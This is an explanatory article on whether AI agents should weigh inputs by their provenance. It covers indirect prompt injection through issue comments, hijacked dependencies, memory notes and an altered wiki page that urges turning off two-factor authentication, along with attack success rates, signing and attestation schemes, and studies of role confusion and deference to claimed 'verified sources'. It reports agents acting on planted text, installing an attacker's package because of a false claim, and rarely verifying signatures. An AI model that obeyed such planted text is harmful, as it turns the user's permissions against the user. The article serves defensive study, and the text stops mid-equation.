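# Should AI agents adjust their suspicion to where an input came from?

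## What trusting an input by its origin means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading inputs and calling tools to do things like run commands, edit files and send email. Much of what it reads comes from people other than the one it works for, and any of that material can carry an attack. Provenance is the record of where an input came from and what it passed through before reaching the agent. How much less suspicious an agent should be when an input's provenance looks good is an unsettled question in AI security.

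Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a crash in a small open-source program. Over the next hour, the agent reads a comment from a stranger on the project's issue page, where anyone can report a bug. The stranger may have buried a request for the project's passwords in it. The agent also reads an update to a dependency, a package of other people's code that the program needs to run, and someone may have broken into the package author's account. It reads a note it saved to its own memory last week, which may include a sentence copied from a web page. Finally, it reads a message from the programmer asking it to leave the login code alone, and the programmer may have pasted in an error report without reading to the end. Most people would still want the agent to be warier of the stranger than of the programmer, but it is hard to decide how much warier, and about what.

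### How a stranger's text reaches the controls

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers on attacks and defences and divides the agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer (the system prompt) and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, naming a tool and the values to give it. Ordinary software executes the call. The result joins the model's context, and the loop starts again from the fetching step. For the coding agent, opening the issue page takes one turn of the loop and installing the update takes another.

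A conventional program receives different inputs through separate interfaces. A carefully written web form that asks for a surname will treat whatever the visitor types as a surname. An agent's inputs are not separated in this way. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model processes as one continuous stream of tokens, or word fragments. Role tags within the stream mark whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and are meant to indicate how much privilege the text has. The model should respond to text under a user tag, but treat text under a tool tag only as information, never as a command. But models learn to respect these tags in training, and nothing in the context prevents a sentence under a tool tag from shaping the next tool call. Models often treat a passage according to how it sounds rather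 than how it is tagged.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content an agent reads while doing someone else's task. An attacker can do this with a comment on the issue page, without contacting the agent directly or accessing the programmer's computer. If the model takes a sentence in the comment for an instruction, the tool call that follows runs with the programmer's permissions. According to AI Engineer's *AI security*, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, and Greshake and collaborators demonstrated the indirect kind in 2023, using material that applications retrieved.

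Three years later the indirect route was still the easier one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI published that August for its GPT-5.6 models. One of them, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. When the attack was in content that an agent was processing, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The tests also differed in setting, so the route alone may not account for Sol's seventy-fold gap. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently at a rate of 3.77%, twenty of them would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.

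New tools give attackers more ways to reach an agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent with broad tool access and many outside data sources can be attacked through far more than its user's prompt.

### Obeying, believing and running

Trusting a text can mean deciding to obey it, believe it, or run it. An agent obeys a text when it lets the text determine what it does, and a source with the right to be obeyed has authority. An agent believes a text when it takes what the text states as true and plans accordingly. It runs a text when it gives the text to a computer to execute as code. The same source can merit one of these kinds of trust but not another.

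| Input | Obey it? | Believe it? | Run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's issue comment | No | Provisionally, until the agent has reproduced the bug | Only in isolation, if a test case needs it |
| Dependency update | No | Mostly, on matters such as its version number | Yes, since an update is useless otherwise |
| Note from the agent's memory | Only where it records what the user asked for | As far as the source it was copied from | Depends on who wrote the command |
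| Message from the user | Yes, within the limits that developers set | Often, though users misdiagnose bugs | Depends on where the user got the code |

Dependencies are the awkward case because an agent isn't expected to take instructions from a package, but installing one can let whoever wrote it do anything the agent's permissions allow. Once the code is running, the model's judgment of it makes no difference, so even a model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would not be protected.

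The user, by contrast, has the most authority of anyone in the example but no special claim to accuracy. If the programmer blames the crash on the wrong file, a good agent looks there first and then reports that the fault lies elsewhere. A compiler, the program that translates source code into code a machine can run, is nearly always right about the line where it stopped, but its output has no authority on whether the user wants that line deleted.

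An agent that decides separately whether to believe an input and whether to obey it can still be led to act by a false claim. A stranger's comment might state, falsely, that the crash disappears once a certain security check is off. The comment contains no order, but an agent that believes it may well switch the check off. Wang and colleagues call tasks of this general type context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to decide what to do from what it finds, for instance by following a configuration file or by doing one thing if a test passes and another if it fails. They object that most benchmarks spell out the whole task in the user's prompt, which makes defences that simply block whatever the agent reads look better than they are. Their own benchmark, AgentPI, has five kinds of context-dependent task. An agent that believed nothing it read would be safe from false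 claims but could not do any of these tasks.

Wang and colleagues also sort an agent's inputs by trust level. They treat prompts from developers and users as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data as partly trusted. That is a reasonable start, but a single trust level cannot describe the dependency, because the agent has to run its code but should not obey any instructions in it.

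### What developers tell their models

The written rules that AI companies give their models are mostly about obeying instructions. Ye and colleagues cite the instruction hierarchy, described by Wallace and colleagues in 2024, on whose instructions should take priority. The hierarchy uses role tags to separate the user's text, tool output and the model's own text, with the aim of preventing adversaries from gaining more authority than they were meant to have.

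OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, applies the same idea in more detail through a chain of command. Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules, which OpenAI sets, then instructions from the developers who build applications, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. The model should give each instruction the level of the message that contains it, and drop any that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level supersedes. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text, images and audio inside someone else's message have no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless somebody higher up has delegated authority to them.

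Under this rule, the stranger's comment has no authority over what the coding agent does. But the levels attach to channels, and a single channel can carry material from different sources. In OpenAI's definitions, the user role holds what end users send and also serves as "a catch-all" for other material the model is meant to receive, so a message in that role may not come from a user.

Origin is even harder to rely on when a user delegates authority to another source. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The page is the one the user named, so the model can detect the attack only from its content. It should notice that the directions contradict ordinary security practice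 and ask the user before changing anything. OpenAI treats this as a case of unclear provenance, as it does when a user pastes in text without reading all of it, and tells the model to err on the side of asking before taking any action that could be harmful.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Manipulation by third parties now has its own entry among the main risks; a year earlier OpenAI had listed it as one of several ways a model could end up with the wrong goal. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. On that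 description, a memory is evidence about the user's wishes that the model can weigh and doubt, and the agent's note to itself would not count as an order.

OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the revision because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. But the more a model infers from context, the more an attacker gains by planting context.

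The rules on running code and calling outside services are less detailed. Under the 2025 text, the model should consider how trustworthy a tool is and, separately, how trustworthy the site or party it connects to is, since a reputable tool can still connect to an unreliable destination. This advice is in a section on side effects, which was then a root rule. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since moved the section to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

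Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, whereas OpenAI has a Model Spec. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap, if anything. The difference matters for provenance because an outsider can test fairly easily whether a model obeyed a tool result when a rule forbade it, but would find it much harder to test whether the model used good judgement about a source.

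All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes this caveat from the new edition, and the 2025 edition included it too.

### Whether suspicion should follow the source

Ye and colleagues give the intuitive argument for adjusting suspicion, which is that a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager but potentially catastrophic from a stranger. Anyone on the internet can post an issue comment, but far fewer people can send a message from the programmer's own keyboard. If an agent can do only a limited amount of checking, it seems wasteful to check both equally.

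Checking inputs also uses up resources and human attention. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that protected the agent reliably while letting it work usefully and quickly. Defences that police the agent's actions could set firm limits, but they often used up to three times the baseline resources or refused so early that the agent was no use for complex tasks. Filters that work on the text used fewer resources, but cleverly altered attacks got past them. OpenAI considers it impractical to have users confirm every step, and adds that people who are constantly asked about trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. An agent that treats its user's every message as a possible attack could therefore end up less safe than one that asks only about what it reads on the wiki page.

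The objection is that attackers choose where to attack. Suppose the coding agent examines issue comments closely but accepts updates from well-known packages with little checking. An attacker who learns this has a reason to ignore the issue page and try to take over a package author's account instead. The low risk that justified the lighter check was measured from how attackers behaved before the check became lighter. The review by Wang and colleagues shows a broadly similar shift, with 20 of the 37 attack papers they collected now using the indirect route and 17 the direct one, though this is evidence of what researchers study and only weak evidence of what criminals do.

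There is better evidence that people who adapt their attacks to a defence succeed far more often than a fixed test would predict. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers routinely reached a 100% attack success rate against models with near-perfect safety scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which was part of the reason for training an automated attacker. Although these results don't directly concern the choice of source, they suggest caution about any measure of a source's safety if the attackers in the test weren't trying to exploit the trust placed in that source.

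The strength of the objection depends on how hard it is for an attacker to switch to a more trusted source. Posting a comment takes almost no effort. Taking over a package author's account takes work, and relaxing suspicion of packages slightly might not make that work worthwhile. But an attacker who can make a hostile file look as if it came from that author needs much less effort, so the answer depends on what each sign of origin proves and how easily someone can fake it.

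## Signals of origin and what each one proves

A signal of origin is any evidence of where an input came from that an agent or its software can read. When the coding agent fetches the dependency update, it may have a package name, an encrypted connection to the registry, a download count, a signature and the publisher's description. An attacker can fake some of these by typing a sentence, but would have to break into somebody's systems to fake others. Even a perfect signal can prove only an identity, or an unbroken path from that identity to the agent. It doesn't show whether the person meant well or whether the content is safe.

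| Signal | Who writes it | What it proves | What it leaves open | What forging it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tag or tool channel | The software that runs the agent | Which channel the text came through | Who wrote the text | Control of that software, though text that sounds like another role is free |
| Web domain over an encrypted connection | A certificate authority | The page came unaltered from that domain's server | Who wrote each part of the page | Control of the domain, or a few dollars for a similar one |
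| Email authentication | The sending domain and its mail servers | The domain authorised the message | Which person wrote it | A stolen mailbox, or very little if the domain has no strict policy |
| Repository or account name | The hosting platform | Somebody logged in to that account acted | Who that person was | A stolen login, or nothing for a similar name |
| Cryptographic signature | Whoever controls the key | That key signed exactly these bytes | Whether to trust the signer or the bytes | Theft of the key, or of the account behind it |
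| Build attestation | The build service | Which repository and workflow produced the file | Whether the source and the build were clean | Getting hostile code into the build |
| Signed prompt or context | The agent's own software | Which agent made a request, and that nobody edited the record | Whether the user wanted the request | The agent's key, though influencing what it signs needs no key |
| Downloads or stars | The platform, by counting | Some number of requests or accounts | Whether people made an informed choice | A script, or a batch of accounts |
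| A text's claim about its author | Whoever wrote the text | Nothing | Everything | One sentence |

### Channels, domains and names

The software around the model writes the role tags. If it also neutralises imitation tags in the text, a stranger who can only post an issue comment cannot give that comment a genuine user tag. The tag then shows which channel a message came through, but not who wrote any text pasted into it. An attacker may not need to forge a tag, though, because Ye and colleagues found that models can confuse roles.

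A web domain is stronger evidence because a third party vouches for it. PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, part of the documentation for the main Python package registry, describes how certificate authorities bind a website's domain to its public key. The agent's software checks the site's certificate when it connects, so the agent can be confident that the page came from that domain and that nobody changed it on the way. But the certificate covers the whole issue page, so the maintainer's reply and the stranger's comment arrive with the same proof of origin. A fraudster can also get a certificate for their own domain as easily as anyone else.

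Three standards help verify which domain an email came from. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending domain signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key in the domain's public records. DMARC requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match one that passed either check, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail. A pass shows that the domain's mail system authorised the message. Messages an attacker sends from a colleague's hijacked mailbox therefore pass too, as does any hostile text the colleague innocently forwards. An agent that reads email through a tool may not see the results of these checks unless the tool passes them on.

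Account and repository names work in much the same way. The platform confirms that somebody logged in to the account, but it has usually not checked who that person is. Forgers often use lookalike names because they are free to register.

People use download counts and stars as a substitute for knowing the publisher, though neither identifies anyone. A popular package probably has more users who would notice something wrong. But the download count includes automated build machines, and it is tied to the package's name rather than to a specific version, so a hostile update published this morning inherits the popularity of every earlier version.

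### What a signature guarantees

To sign a file, the publisher computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature by an unknown key shows only that somebody with that key signed the file, so an installer also needs to know which key to trust for which package. Gaynor argues in *Signatures are like backups* that working this out is the difficult part.

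Sigstore, a free signing service for software, ties signatures to accounts that people and build systems already have. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that the signer logged in with a given identity at a given time. It doesn't guarantee that the signer was the account's rightful owner, that they should have signed the file, or that the software is any good. PyPI (2024) dropped the older PGP signatures, which relied on long-lived keys, and now supports attestations built on Sigstore.

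### One attestation from source code to installation

An attestation is a signed statement of how and where a piece of software was built. Suppose the coding agent's dependency comes from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and its authors use trusted publishing, which lets a build service upload releases without a stored password. The attestation then depends on several parties.

1. Someone with write access adds a change to the project's repository on GitHub. Everyone with that access has to be honest and in control of their own account.
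2. A workflow, which is a list of build steps kept in the repository, runs on a machine that GitHub hosts. GitHub has to run it faithfully, and whoever supplied the build tools and cached files has to be honest too.
3. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token identifying the repository and workflow. GitHub must issue accurate tokens, and no other code in the build may copy this one.
4. The workflow creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key with the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate binding the key to the workflow's identity. An attacker who controlled Fulcio could issue certificates for any identity. A public log records them all, so the project could spot one it never requested, but only if somebody is watching the log.
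5. The workflow signs a statement containing the package's digest and where it was built, then discards the private key. Rekor, a second public log, records the signature and its time. Rekor has to be honest about the time, because that is how a verifier knows the certificate was valid when the workflow used it.
6. npm accepts the upload if it comes from the workflow in the package's settings. Whoever can edit those settings has to be honest.
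7. The installer checks the package. Following SLSA's *Build* guidance, it verifies the signature with keys it already trusts, matches the digest to the file it downloaded, confirms that it recognises the build service, and compares the repository and build settings with the ones it expected. Whoever supplied the trusted keys and the expected values has to have got them right.

If the installer does this check itself, it doesn't have to rely on npm to keep the file intact. An impostor who registers a similar package also can't produce an attestation from a repository they don't control. But a maintainer who turns hostile can still pass all seven steps.

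SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how hard a build is to tamper with. npm's built-in attestations meet Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing secrets. According to SLSA, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 shifts trust from each individual developer to the build platform, though GitHub's current route to Level 3 uses a shared workflow, which transfers some of that trust to whoever controls the workflow.

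GitHub wrote in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that its new publishing credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". In the TanStack compromise of May 2026, however, attackers copied one from a build machine's memory and published malicious packages with valid attestations, in which every field was accurate. npm has since added a check on content as well as origin. Maintainers who stage a release for approval can now approve it only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

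All of this depends on somebody performing step seven. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* points out that signing does not make a supply chain more secure if nobody verifies the signatures. On npm, verification is a separate command, and npm's *Verifying registry signatures* lists installing the dependencies as a prerequisite, so any installation scripts that the user's settings allow have already run by then. pnpm, an alternative installer, can act earlier. Its *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker publishing evidence than previous releases had, for instance if a package that always came from a trusted workflow arrives without any attestation.

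Many packages also have no attestation to verify. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reports attestations on only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages that April. If this one person's count is roughly right, an agent that refused every package without an attestation could hardly build anything.

### Signing the agent's own instructions

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply similar methods inside the agent. As an agent works, it turns the user's request into smaller requests to its tools, and each of these becomes a signed object:

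P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

Here σ is a signature over the other fields and some metadata, made with the agent's private key. The parent field links the request to the one it came from, and each request also carries the user's original words. The policy lists what the request may and may not touch. A new request gets only the permissions that its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and inherits every prohibition any of them imposes. If the programmer's original request ruled out reading passwords, no later request can allow it, whatever justification the model generates.

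A hash chain protects the agent's working record. After each tool call, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

where Hₙ is the previous digest, σ is now the signature on the call, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. If someone edits an old entry, the later digests no longer match.

The scheme proves which agent made a request and that nobody has altered the history since, provided that the registry of agents' keys is sound and model providers return unmodified output. It does not prove that the user wanted the request, and Rajagopalan and Rao accept that it neither verifies intent nor prevents the misuse of legitimate permissions. In one of their examples, an attacker inserts a false line into the history to give a user administrator rights, and the insertion breaks the chain. But if the agent read the same line on a web page through an ordinary tool call, the line would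 enter the chain as a genuine result. If the model then acted on it, the agent would sign the resulting request with its own valid key, and only a correctly written policy could stop it.

They report 100% detection across six categories of attack with no false positives, but describe only representative attacks and defer the full evaluation to a later version. Their implementation extends a platform from Rajagopalan's company. The guarantees about permissions follow from the construction and don't depend on the attack tests, but the detection rate deserves less weight until the details are published.

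### Who has standing to make a claim

An agent may know exactly who published a text and still believe a claim that the publisher was in no position to make. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chose between two packages. One had been updated fourteen months more recently than the other and had 69 times the weekly downloads. The less popular package's publisher used their own account and gave the agent no instructions, but the package's description included one false sentence saying that it was the maintained successor to its rival, which had been frozen. The agent installed the less popular package.

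Standing, in this sense, is a publisher's entitlement to make claims about a particular subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own packages, but not to declare a competitor's package dead. Standing limits whom an agent should believe on a given subject, much as authority limits whom it should obey.

In 72 pairs of this kind, the model chose the attacker's package every time when there was no defence. Adding a valid signature reduced that to 69, a drop small enough to be chance. In half the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim about the rival, although the signature showed only who had published the package. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words made no difference, and the attack succeeded all 72 times. The model would repeat the label and then reason as if the claim were established. With an added warning that nobody had checked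 such statements, the attack still succeeded 51 times.

Louck and colleagues therefore move the decision into software. A language model, separate from the agent, reduces each claim to a speaker s, a subject u, a predicate p and a value v. The claim is admissible if s = u, or if s belongs to AUTHORITY(p), the set of parties designated in the registry to make that type of statement. The registry already records who the speaker is, and nobody has to establish whether the rival is really frozen. The software deletes any sentence containing an inadmissible claim from the description before the agent chooses.

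This stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and changed none of 348 honest choices. Across thirteen other models, the undefended attack succeeded in about half of 840 decisions, with rates ranging from 0% for one model to 87.5% for another. Deleting the sentence stopped about nine-tenths of those successful attacks.

The attacks were all synthetic, and extracting claims from prose is error-prone. Two extraction models flagged honest descriptions at similar rates, but of the eight that at least one model flagged, both flagged only two. A genuine warning about a flaw in someone else's package would be inadmissible unless the registry had designated the warning's author to give such warnings. Publishers also have full standing to make false claims about their own packages.

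### Whether coding assistants look

These signals help an agent only if it, or the software around it, reads them. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether assistants read them without being asked. Shan registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the first trial. A seeded random procedure selected six projects from a list of 87, three in supercomputing and three in quantum computing. In each trial, Shan gave an assistant a copy of a project in an isolated container and asked it to install the project. Shan judged behaviour from the container's logs and ignored what the assistants said about themselves.

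Each project came in nine versions. One was unmodified. Four each had one valid signal: a signed release, a build attestation, a list of the software's components, or a statement of the project's official channels. Two had a signature or an attestation from the wrong issuer, as a hijacked release might. One had all four valid signals, and the last reproduced real contradictions in the project's own metadata. Assistants ran with or without an approval step before each command.

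The main study used three models and 1,920 trials. A supplement tested three more capable models on only the unmodified and all-signals versions, and stopped early when spending reached the $100 cap.

| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before installing, or without ever installing | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen2.5-coder:14b (run locally) | 1,200 | 0 | No fee |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 360 | 0 | $0.014 |
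| claude-sonnet-5 | 360 | 9 | $0.103 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | $0.048 |
| gpt-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 | $0.068 |
| claude-fable-5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 | $1.001 |

In the main study, an assistant opened a signal in time in 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), and in three of those nine it never installed anything. Eight of the nine were among the 1,344 trials with an added signal, and none were among the 384 with the unmodified project, but this difference was not statistically significant in Shan's test (p = 0.50). No assistant in either part of the study ran a command to verify anything, so none could have told a forged signature from a real one.

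Paying more did not help. Sonnet opened a signal in nine trials, at a total cost of $4.11 for each of them, while Fable cost about ten times as much per trial and opened none. Requiring approval didn't help either. The assistant opened a signal in three trials when it had to ask for approval and in six when it ran freely. However, a script granted all 4,498 requests, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with a human who might refuse.

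The result covers a kind of software that rarely carries signals of origin. In an earlier check of 30 supercomputing and quantum projects, Shan found two with signed releases and one with an attestation, so assistants had little reason to expect such signals. Most of the nine trials involved the same project, whose lack of Python package metadata may have led the assistant to explore further. The containers had no network access, so an assistant could not consult a public log or download a missing verification tool. About two thirds of the installation commands failed, mostly because dependencies were missing. Each way of running the assistants also used only one fixed prompt.

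The assistants may not have checked the signatures because they were given a copy of the software and asked to install it, so they took the choice of software as already made. A person given the same job by a colleague might not check either. The study can't distinguish this deference from neglect, and an agent choosing a package from a public registry might behave differently.

Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification, because neither the models nor the approval step did. That design has not been tested, but results from Louck and colleagues also support it. Shan's assistants rarely looked for a signature, and when Louck and colleagues gave a model one, it treated the signature as support for an unrelated claim. Encrypted connections already avoid both problems, because ordinary software rejects a bad certificate before the model sees the page.

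## How language models respond to source cues

Shan's assistants almost never opened a signature, but a model can't avoid processing the source cues already in its context. These include role tags, publishers' names, phrases like "according to the verified source", and writing style. Researchers have tested many of these by changing only the cue and keeping the statement the same. Models usually respond to the cues, but an attacker can write many of them.

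### How a model places text in a role

Ye and colleagues built a tool for measuring which role a model assigns to a passage, whatever its tag. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from that list. Real conversations would make poor training data for a probe of roles, because text under a user tag nearly always reads like a user too, and the probe could learn the style instead of the tag. So they took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in each of five tags: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output. The words were the same every time, which left the probe only the effect of the tag to learn. For a token t with hidden state h, the probe then gives

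Userness(t) = P(user | h)

This is the probability, according to the probe, that the model represents the token as user text. The other roles have matching scores.

Ye and colleagues first ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. Although the probe was trained only on the effect of tags, the writing style produced the same internal pattern without them and overrode them when the two conflicted. Ye and colleagues call this "role confusion" in their title. They found the same effect in four open models with 200 real conversations. When they wrapped users' messages in tool tags, the messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output.

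To test whether the confusion matters for security, they had an agent summarise web pages. Each page contained the same hostile command, surrounded by one of 212 framings, and they measured Userness on the words of the command alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Framings that simply attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. The table of signals above lists such a plain-text claim as proving nothing, but it still moved the command towards the role that carries the user's authority.

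The framings differed in more than their claims about authorship, so the rise from 2% to 70% doesn't prove that role confusion caused the successes. However, Ye and colleagues found that Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role each framing declared. They also have more direct evidence from an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning. When they rewrote the imitation in a neutral style but kept its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a linear probe can find only simple patterns.

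In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tried a version of the role probe on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts. This was not a strict replication, because their score measured how much the text resembled a system message instead of a user's. Successful attacks scored higher than harmless prompts 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. This fits the idea that attacks work better when the model mistakes where they came from. But a measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task picked out successful attacks better, at 95% and 89%, so role confusion is probably one part of what goes wrong.

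Wording the tags better may not help much if a text's style can override them inside the model. This is one reason some researchers want to mark origin in the model's architecture.

### Changing only the label

In those attacks the attacker wrote the cue. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier case, in which the prompt labels the source of a statement and the model only has to take the label into account. In each of its 450 tasks, an agent chooses its next tool call. In one example, an email agent has a request to send Alice a contract, a current directory entry for her, an old address from memory and a note from an outsider. The agent is allowed to use the directory entry to decide where to send the contract, but not the old address or the note.

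The researchers added one statement to each complete prompt, once with its source marked as trusted and once as untrusted. The statement either supported the correct action or proposed a different one. A written policy specified which sources could determine the choice. Across five open models, switching the label changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases where the statement proposed a different action and 1.7% of cases where it supported the correct one. The researchers then repeated the test without the policy.

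| Model | Choice changed, supporting statement | Choice changed, competing statement | Errors with an untrusted competitor, no policy | The same, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 0.8% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.1% | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.3% | 15.0% | 27.2% | 28.1% |
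| All five | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.9% | 9.5% |

The changes are rare partly because each prompt already contained enough evidence to determine the right action. When the label did change the outcome, it usually helped. Marking a competing statement as untrusted changed 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

Labelling a competing statement as untrusted cut its influence by only about half, though under the policy it should have had none. Liao and colleagues also scored how strongly each model favoured the right action, using log-odds (for a probability p, log-odds are log(p/(1 − p))). A competing statement lowered that score by 2.08 on average when it was marked as trusted and by 1.10 when the same statement was marked as untrusted.

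The policy cut errors from 14.9% to 9.5% when the competing statement was marked as untrusted. Mistral accounts for two thirds of that reduction, and DeepSeek did not improve. The policy also cut errors when the competing statement was marked as trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%, while the share of choices that depended on the label stayed just above 5%. It seems to have made the models more careful in general, but not much better at telling sources apart.

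An agent can also act correctly while depending on the wrong source. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old saved preference was for four. Qwen3-4B booked two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation from the prompt, it booked four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. They found this pattern, which an ordinary test of the complete prompt would miss, in 2.4% of the comparisons where they removed a piece of valid evidence.

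These tasks mix good and bad sources by design, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in use. The label was a line of text, and a model might respond differently to the real channel a statement came through. It is also somewhat unclear which sources should count as authorised. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the original labels 79% of the time.

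### Deference to a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, measured belief rather than obedience. They asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source", and counted only the questions each model got right without the note. In seven of the models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of those correct answers. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

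The wording of the note made a large difference, even when the question and the wrong answer stayed the same. In all five open models, a note worded as a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and a note citing a verified source flipped the most. Most of the eight models also followed the note more often than they followed a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

Developers already train models not to agree with users too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. If deference to sources were the same fault, that training might cure both. Kumar and Chopra tested this by editing the models' hidden states as they ran. They recorded the hidden states at one layer for many questions with no note, averaged them, and subtracted that average from the average with the source's note. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states that represents the difference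 the source makes. They computed a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction v, scaled to length one, from a hidden state h, they calculated

h′ = h − (h · v)v

which leaves everything in h except the part that lies along v. Then they asked the questions again. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each model went along with the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source gave the answer | Change when a user gave it |
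|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction reduced deference to a source only a little, if at all, in all three models. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions are also nearly parallel, so only a small part of each direction distinguishes the two behaviours.

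A second experiment supports the distinction between following a source and following a user. Kumar and Chopra isolated the part of the hidden states that differs between the two and shifted it without changing the prompt. Making a source's internal representation more like a user's closed 55% to 61% of the gap in how far the models followed each. A model that has learned to disagree with its user may therefore still accept claims stated confidently on a web page, so developers need to test how it responds to both.

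Removing a direction is not yet a practical defence. It requires access to the model's internals, and its effect varies between models. One version lowered agreement with wrong sources from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5, but only from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS, and it had almost no effect in Gemma-4, which readily followed the notes. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the edited models could still learn from a source that was right, and they often chose the layer that gave the largest effect, which tends to overstate the result. None of the models took actions based on the claims it accepted.

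### Tool results and text that reads like one

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer, either as a tool's output or in a user's message. All nine adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the tool.

They explain part of this by how much weight a model keeps on its own view. Let S be the log of how much likelier the model thinks the proposed answer is than the true one before it sees any evidence, and M the same quantity afterwards. They fit

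M = wS + φ

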